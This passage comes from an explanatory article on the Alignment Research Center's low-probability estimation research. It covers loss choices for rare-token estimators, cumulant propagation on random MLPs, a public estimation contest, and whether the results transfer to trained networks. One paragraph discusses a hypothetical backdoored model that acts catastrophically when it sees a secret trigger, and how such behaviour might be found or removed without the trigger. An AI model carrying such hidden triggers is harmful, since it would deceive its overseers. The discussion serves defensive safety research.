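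More seriously, the fit needs true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. It can also hide a systematic bias, since the constant a can correct a method whose estimates are always a hundred times too high. The calibrated loss mostly measures whether a method's outputs carry information about which tokens are rarer, and by how much.

By this measure, GLD barely beat the constant, QLD did clearly better, and both importance sampling methods did better still. ITGIS did best on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because linear approximations fit larger models less well and interactions between tokens matter more in them. The results varied a lot across the eight distributions.

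In the comment thread *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper*, the former ARC researcher David Matolcsi wrote that the paper "reports a negative result about our agenda", because the method inspired by ARC's ideas, QLD, did worse than the baseline, by which he meant importance sampling. He did not think first experiments could settle the matter. QLD did beat naive sampling in the same experiment, so whether the result counts as a success depends on which baseline is used.

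### A different penalty, a different winner

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, went back to the same models and distributions without the calibration step. Their loss for an estimate g of a true probability p is

p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p) / (t + ε)^α dt, integrated from t = p to t = g.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, overestimating and underestimating by the same factor give about the same loss, while a higher α penalizes underestimates more. With ε = 0 and α = 2, the loss is exactly the Itakura–Saito loss. The factor in front makes the loss for a given relative error about the same for a token with probability 10⁻⁹ as for one with probability 10⁻⁵.

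They also fixed a bug in ARC's published code for QLD. The corrected version performs better than Wu and Hilton reported, so the bug accounts for part of QLD's original deficit.

Their own method, GA-AMLS, adapts a technique from physics simulation called adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks one very rare event into a chain of fairly common ones. It first fits a heavy-tailed distribution to 65,536 whitened activations. It then takes 2,000 activation vectors and scores each by the target's logit minus the highest other logit. The algorithm sets a threshold that about 40% of the vectors pass, discards the rest, and copies those that passed until it has 2,000 again. A random walk guided by the fitted distribution spreads the copies out without letting any fall below the threshold. The algorithm repeats this with higher thresholds until the target's logit is the highest, then multiplies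 together the fractions that passed each threshold. Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 rounds, since 0.4²³ is roughly 7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

These are the average losses that Parulekar and Liu report, where lower is better:

| α | Layers | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 455.9 | 225.3 | 67.3 | 17.3 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 453.0 | 443.0 | 53.7 | 50.8 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 380.2 | 706.7 | 47.0 | 27.6 |
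| 2 | 1 | 312,000 | 83,800 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2 | 2 | 285,000 | 338,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 2 | 4 | 279,000 | 538,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

GA-AMLS has a lower loss than QLD in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and input distribution at α = 1.5, and in none at α = 2. QLD tends to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens, which protects it when the loss penalizes underestimates heavily. GA-AMLS's estimates are closer to the truth on average but more scattered, and a few severe underestimates ruin its score at α = 2. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice of method should depend on how the estimates will be used. Someone auditing for catastrophes may prefer estimates that are too high, while someone who has to investigate every alarm may not.

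The importance sampling methods, which did best in 2024, now come last by a wide margin, mainly because the two studies treat estimates of zero differently. In 2024, calibration replaced a zero with a reasonable guess. Here, with the ε used for α = 2, the penalty for a zero is about 3,000 for a token with probability 10⁻⁹ and about 30 million for one with probability 10⁻⁵. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge that the scores of methods that often return zero depend on ε, but find that the comparison between GA-AMLS and QLD depends on it much less.

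The table has no column for a constant guess, the 2024 stand-in for naive sampling, but its loss can be bounded. At α = 1.5 and with ε negligible, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of m has a loss of 2(√m + 1/√m) − 4. A guess of 10⁻⁷ for every token would be wrong by a factor of at most 100, so its loss would be at most 16.2, which is lower than every average in the upper half of the table. At α = 2, a guess of 10⁻⁶ for every token has a loss of at most 6.7, which is lower than every average in the lower half.

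Choosing such a constant requires knowing that all the tokens' probabilities lie between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and a constant doesn't show which tokens are rarer. Still, without calibration, the published averages do not show any of the four methods beating a well-chosen constant. The 2024 finding that the methods' estimates contain more information than a constant depends on fitting those estimates to the true probabilities.

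The comparison also doesn't give the methods equal compute, which ARC's standard would require. GA-AMLS takes 300 to 400 times as long per token as QLD, and three to seven times as long as the importance sampling methods. Its accuracy also depends heavily on the distribution it assumes. When Parulekar and Liu checked 12 tokens with hexadecimal inputs, 92% of the estimates were a thousand times too low under a normal distribution, but none were under the distribution with the heaviest tails. When they removed the tokens with the least reliable reference values, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD consistently at α = 1.5, though it stayed ahead if the rarest remaining tokens got extra weight.

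### Is naive sampling too weak a rival?

One commenter on Neyman's post suggested replacing "random sampling" with "simple Monte Carlo" to distinguish it from better sampling methods, and added that ARC's techniques might help to choose a better proposal distribution for importance sampling. Neyman replied that sophisticated samplers outperform simple Monte Carlo by exploiting structure, and that a mechanistic estimator can exploit the same structure. The commenter agreed about the structure but thought this made the contrast with sampling irrelevant, because understanding structure helps with or without sampling.

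Better samplers already work on language models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed query when it chooses its words at random. The method steers the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version, draws answers from that version, and reweights them. For most queries in a benchmark of harmful requests, 1,000 of these samples gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary ones. However, 10,000 ordinary samples are too few to check estimates far below 10⁻⁴.

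Samplers can also learn from their samples. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) combines importance sampling with a learned predictor that estimates how likely the event is from the beginning of a text. Fitting the predictor on separate samples keeps the final estimate right on average.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledges that it did not try the strongest sampling methods available. Its post about the 2024 experiments, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, names twisted sequential Monte Carlo as one that might have beaten ITGIS and MHIS. ARC left such methods out because it was more interested in activation extrapolation, which does not need to find an input that triggers the event.

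Importance sampling needs to find inputs that produce the rare output, which can be infeasible. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit string that looks random. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that produces a particular string. A gradual search doesn't help, because the hash of a nearly right input doesn't show how to improve it. Importance sampling would therefore estimate the string's probability as zero, whereas treating the hash as random immediately gives about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

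That probability is negligible on ordinary inputs, but someone who already knew a trigger could use it. Neyman gives the example of a model that acts catastrophically when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number published as a factoring challenge. ARC would like to train this behaviour away without factoring the number. Hilton suggests describing the dangerous inputs implicitly, for instance as all inputs whose hash begins with a long string of zeros. An estimator might be able to work from this description even if nobody can produce such an input.

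ARC's other argument is about training. Lowering an importance sampling estimate means finding inputs that trigger the event and training the model on them, which is essentially ordinary adversarial training. Activation extrapolation needs no such inputs, so it might reach behaviour that adversarial training cannot. ARC notes that latent adversarial training, which perturbs a network's internal values, doesn't need them either. *Where did D go*, a post from outside ARC, agrees that removing a mechanism nobody can reliably trigger requires acting on the mechanism itself, but objects that ARC has proved its estimators accurate only on uniform inputs, not on inputs chosen by an adversary.

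These are good reasons to want methods that don't search for triggers, but they don't make naive sampling a demanding test. GA-AMLS is itself a sampling method, and it doesn't need a triggering input because it samples activations. Its weakness is that there may be no real text that produces the activations it finds.

Naive sampling is a stronger benchmark in the worst case. Something like a hash function has no structure for more sophisticated samplers to exploit, so an estimator that matches naive sampling there also matches the best known sampler. Trained language models do have such structure, so the best available sampler is a fairer test on them. Hilton acknowledged in 2025 that ARC had not demonstrated its principle on realistic transformers, where a mechanistic algorithm would have to find and use all the structure that training creates, and ARC went back to networks with random weights.

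## Can methods that draw no samples beat sampling on neural networks?

Methods that draw no samples can beat sampling if the network has random weights and is wide and fairly shallow. Wu and colleagues proved a version of this in 2026, and in their experiments the best algorithms were up to about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. ARC has no comparable result for trained networks, and very deep networks are a problem even when their weights are random.

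The networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) that take n numbers and pass them through L hidden layers of n neurons each. Each layer multiplies its input by an n × n matrix of weights and then applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A final matrix produces the n outputs. The weights are independent normal draws with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a standard starting point for training, and the inputs are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1.

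The algorithm receives the weights of one network and must estimate that network's average output over all inputs. Most theory of wide random networks instead fixes the input and averages over the weights. That average is exactly zero, because flipping the signs in the last matrix flips the sign of the output. For a single network with one hidden layer, the average over inputs is typically about 0.8 away from zero.

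### How cumulant propagation works

Cumulants summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Third-order cumulants involve three variables at a time; if X, Y and Z have mean zero, their third-order cumulant is E[XYZ]. A normal distribution's cumulants above the second order are all zero, so a list of cumulants up to order K describes a distribution as a normal one plus corrections.

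The algorithm carries such a list through the network:

1. It starts with the inputs, whose means are 0, variances 1 and other cumulants 0.
2. At each weight matrix it computes the cumulants of the weighted sums. A covariance needs two copies of the matrix, a third-order cumulant three, and so on. This step adds no error of its own.
3. At each ReLU it replaces the function with a sum of Hermite polynomials, a family suited to normal distributions. Cutting this sum short gives the best polynomial approximation of its degree if the neuron's input is normal. A formula then turns the cumulants of the inputs into approximate cumulants of the outputs.
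4. After the last matrix it returns the means.

In the first hidden layer, each neuron's input is a weighted sum of independent normal variables, so it is exactly normal. If its variance is s², the neuron's average output is s/√(2π), or about 0.4s. Second-layer inputs are weighted sums of ReLU outputs, which are not normal. In a wide network these sums are close to normal, for the same reason that the total of many dice rolls is, and the higher cumulants measure the remaining difference.

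The third step is accurate because different neurons in a wide network are only weakly correlated. If the inputs Zᵢ and Zⱼ of two neurons are jointly normal, the covariance of their outputs is

Cov[φ(Zᵢ), φ(Zⱼ)] = Σₖ aₖ(i) aₖ(j) Cov[Zᵢ, Zⱼ]ᵏ / k!, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, ...

where φ is the ReLU and the a's are its Hermite coefficients. The covariance of two different neurons is typically about 1/√n. At width 256 that is 1/16, and its next powers are 1/256 and 1/4,096, so the later terms hardly matter. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which is around 1, and its powers don't shrink.

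Wu and colleagues therefore handle repeated neurons separately. They expand powers of the ReLU as well as the ReLU itself, which gives quantities such as the variance directly. When K is odd, they also track one extra number, a sum of certain cumulants of order K + 1. When they removed both adjustments, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider, and the method no longer matched sampling.

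### What the theorems guarantee

With cumulants up to order K, the mean squared error is of order 1/nᴷ. The largest table of cumulants has nᴷ entries, and passing it through a weight matrix takes about nᴷ⁺¹ operations. Sampling needs about nᴷ runs for the same accuracy, and each run takes n² operations, so the total is about nᴷ⁺². At exactly these accuracies, sampling takes about n times as many operations as cumulant propagation.

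The advantage shrinks at tolerances in between. Getting slightly more accuracy than order K − 1 provides requires order K, which then takes about as long as sampling. The first theorem covers all these tolerances, so it guarantees only a match with sampling, which is a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n²/ε².

For K of 3 or more, a "factorised" version stores the largest table as products of smaller ones, which saves another factor of n without changing the answer. By the second theorem, this version needs time of order n/ε², provided ε² is of order 1/n² or smaller. At width 256, that condition means aiming for at least the accuracy of roughly 65,000 samples.

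Both theorems assume that the activation functions are polynomials and that the number of layers stays fixed as the width grows. ReLU is not a polynomial, though Wu and colleagues believe they could extend the proofs to it. The theorems also require the tolerance to shrink no faster than some inverse power of the width. So they don't cover networks of fixed width with an ever larger computing budget, or networks whose depth grows without limit, and nobody knows whether a mechanistic estimator can match sampling in either case. The matching sampling principle is therefore only partly proved, even for random MLPs.

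Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error, divided by the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the network's depth and n is its width. If so, the ratio of depth to width limits the error.

### Results at width 256

The experiments used ReLU networks with 2 to 12 hidden layers and values of K from 1 to 4. Wu and colleagues computed their reference answers by drawing 2³⁴ samples (about 17 billion) per network.

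At width 256, the factorised algorithms beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they started to do worse than sampling once K reached 4. Adding higher cumulants can make the estimate worse when a network is too narrow for its depth. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random draws, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

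These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The algorithms often lose to sampling in actual running time, because operations that make up a small fraction of the arithmetic take most of the time. The counts also leave out redundant work that the current code does on symmetric tables. Wu and colleagues expect better code to fix this.

The rare-event test replaced the last ReLU with a function that returns 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the network's average output is the probability that this input exceeds 3. With four hidden layers and K = 3, the algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Its relative error was below 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than 1/5,695, or about two in a million. Always guessing zero would give a relative error of 100%, so the algorithm succeeded where sampling fails. It beat all the baselines down to probabilities almost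 10,000 times lower than 1/5,695.

The estimates are also differentiable, so gradient descent can train a network on them. Wu and colleagues trained a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher network of width 16 without running either on any input. This worked, but ordinary training on samples was slightly more efficient for the same computation per step. They suggest that the estimates may get worse as training moves the student away from random weights.

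### Half-spaces and a partly trained network

ARC's first success against the sampling benchmark was on a geometry problem. The task was to estimate the probability that a random direction in n-dimensional space is within 90 degrees of every direction in a fixed set of k random directions. This is also the probability that every neuron in a one-layer ReLU network is active. Each condition cuts the space in half, so presuming independence gives 2⁻ᵏ. However, the k directions are not exactly perpendicular, which changes the probability. For two directions 60 degrees apart, it is 1/3 rather than 1/4.

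The algorithm that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described in 2025 adds one condition at a time. It keeps a low-degree polynomial that approximates whether all the conditions so far hold, multiplies it by the next condition, and replaces the product with the best approximation of the same low degree. At the end it computes the polynomial's average exactly. A larger computing budget allows a higher degree. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) calls this approach deduction–projection, and also applies it to counting the solutions of random logic formulas and to the permanents of random matrices. In 2025 ARC had no general solution for directions drawn from a lopsided distribution, or for directions that a learning algorithm had chosen.

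ARC's first serious attempt at a trained network used one that was very close to random. It has one very wide hidden layer with random weights, and gradient descent trains only the output weights. Even this is enough to break cumulant propagation, because trained output weights can make high-order cumulants larger than the low-order ones that the algorithm keeps.

ARC's alternative approximates the network, up to its final activation function, with a high-degree polynomial. The explanation π supplies the polynomial's coefficients, and ARC believes an algorithm could learn them as the network trains. The estimator must then sum an infinite series built from the coefficients. It can do this by brute force if the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input. In 2025, ARC had only a partial solution for layers that are large but not enormous.

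### A public contest

In 2026 ARC invited outsiders to improve on its algorithms. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026) asked entrants to estimate the average outputs of random MLPs, which at first had width 256 and eight hidden layers. AIcrowd ran the contest and allowed any method, including sampling, although the organisers expected the best methods to be mechanistic.

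The score is the mean squared error multiplied by the fraction of the computing budget used, which is counted as at least one tenth. A lower score is better. Above that minimum, ordinary sampling gets the same score however many samples it draws, because halving the number of samples doubles the error. So if a method above the minimum scores 50 times lower than sampling, sampling would need 50 times as much computation as the method to be as accurate. In both main phases, the budget was enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network.

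Sampling won Phase 1, which used networks of width 256 with 32 hidden layers. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations on sampling. In *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, jamesrahenry (2026) reports that many of the documented ones replaced independent draws with a fixed set of input directions spread very evenly over a sphere; in one team's comparison, independent draws had 2.4 times the error of such a set. One of the best-scoring published entries, from Team Puffi, also calculated cumulants through the first nine layers and used them to correct its samples, which reduced the error by about 18%.

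Team Puffi also entered a sample-free estimator with a low-compute approximation to the fourth-order cumulants. It had 77% less error than ARC's factorised method with K = 3, but scored about two and a half times worse than ordinary sampling. The winners may have known better techniques, since *A technique census of Phase 1* reports that most high-scoring entrants published nothing. The organisers also removed two entries with scores far better than any published technique could explain.

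For Phase 2, the organisers switched to networks with width 1,024 and 16 layers, explicitly to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive, and the result reversed. *Everything we tried*, by the one-person team 504aldo, reported a score about 200 times better than ordinary sampling. The team used a version of ARC's K = 3 algorithm, with code written by the AI model Claude. ARC's published version would have needed 3.7 times the allowed budget.

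| Phase | Width | Layers | L/n | Ordinary sampling's score | Sample-free score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ (Team Puffi) |
| 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.4 × 10⁻⁹ (504aldo) |

The two sample-free methods differ, but the change in network shape alone could explain most of the reversal. L/n fell by a factor of eight, so under the conjecture of Wu and colleagues the limit on the error at K = 3 falls by a factor of 8³, or 512. Phase 2's ratio of 1/64 also matches that of the four-layer networks in their experiments, where cumulant propagation already worked well. The contest supports their account of where the method works more than it extends the method to deep networks.

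On 10 September, 504aldo was about tenth on the public leaderboard and did not know how the leaders had done better. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026, and the winners were due to be announced on 15 November. The leaderboard scores are provisional because the final ranking uses new networks.

It is also debatable how mechanistic the 504aldo method is. It estimates part of the fourth-order cumulants with 16 constants fitted to eight other networks, instead of computing them in full. ARC's informal rule forbids generalising from observed cases without a reason, and nobody has explained why these constants work. ARC also prefers methods that don't rely heavily on fine-tuned constants, according to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*. But an earlier version without the 16 constants already scored about 50 times better than sampling, so the method doesn't need them to beat sampling.

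### Do random networks say anything about trained ones?

One objection is that nobody needs to know the average output of an untrained network. Its weights lack the learned structure that ARC hopes to use to catch rare catastrophes, and real inputs are not independent normal variables.

Sampling can also be too easy to beat on random networks. In the ARC researcher's example of exploding gradients, answering zero is enough. This doesn't explain the results of Wu and colleagues, because the weights they chose keep the average outputs well away from zero. But a win on some other kind of random network might show very little.

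The Alignment Research Center compares its plan to a proof by induction. Every network starts random, so random networks are the base case. The inductive step would be an algorithm that updates the explanation after each step of training, tracking which high-order cumulants have become important. ARC researchers argue that trained networks still contain all the mess of random ones, with learned structure on top. Interpretability researchers often explain part of a behaviour and then run into this mess. With an estimator that already handles it, they might be able to concentrate on what training adds.

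Wu and colleagues suggest separating structure from randomness. Suppose, for example, that training adds one strong pattern to a random n × n weight matrix. The explanation could describe the pattern with about 2n numbers, and the estimator could treat the rest of the matrix as random. More generally, ARC would like to describe trained weights as a typical draw from a more structured distribution, but it doubts that this works exactly as stated. For example, a network might first scramble its own weights with a function that is hard to reverse, and the structure that matters would then be in the scrambled result.

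A little evidence suggests that such methods can work outside the random case. Wu and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Fischer and colleagues, who trained small networks on images of handwritten digits using only means and covariances. They summarised the real images of each digit by these statistics, so neither the weights nor the inputs were purely random. The study shows that the approach can train a network on real data, but not that it estimates the network's behaviour more accurately than sampling would.

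Real inputs may be the easier part of the problem, at least in simple cases. Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center considers inputs from a normal distribution with a known variance and an unknown mean. We can estimate the mean from T observed inputs, then use that estimate to calculate the network's average output. If the network just squares its input, and the true mean and variance are both 1, averaging the T squares has a mean squared error of 6/T. Estimating the mean first reduces this to about 4/T. The gain depends on knowing what kind of distribution the inputs come from, and this is much harder to know for the questions people ask a chatbot.

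The inductive step is the weak point of the analogy, since training just one layer led ARC to look for a different algorithm. The base case is usually easy in a proof by induction, but here it is also unfinished for deep and narrow networks. ARC has proposed random recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly, as a test that falls between the base case and the inductive step. These networks can carry out any computation, so interesting structure can arise in them by chance, and ARC thinks that solving them might be major progress towards the general principle.
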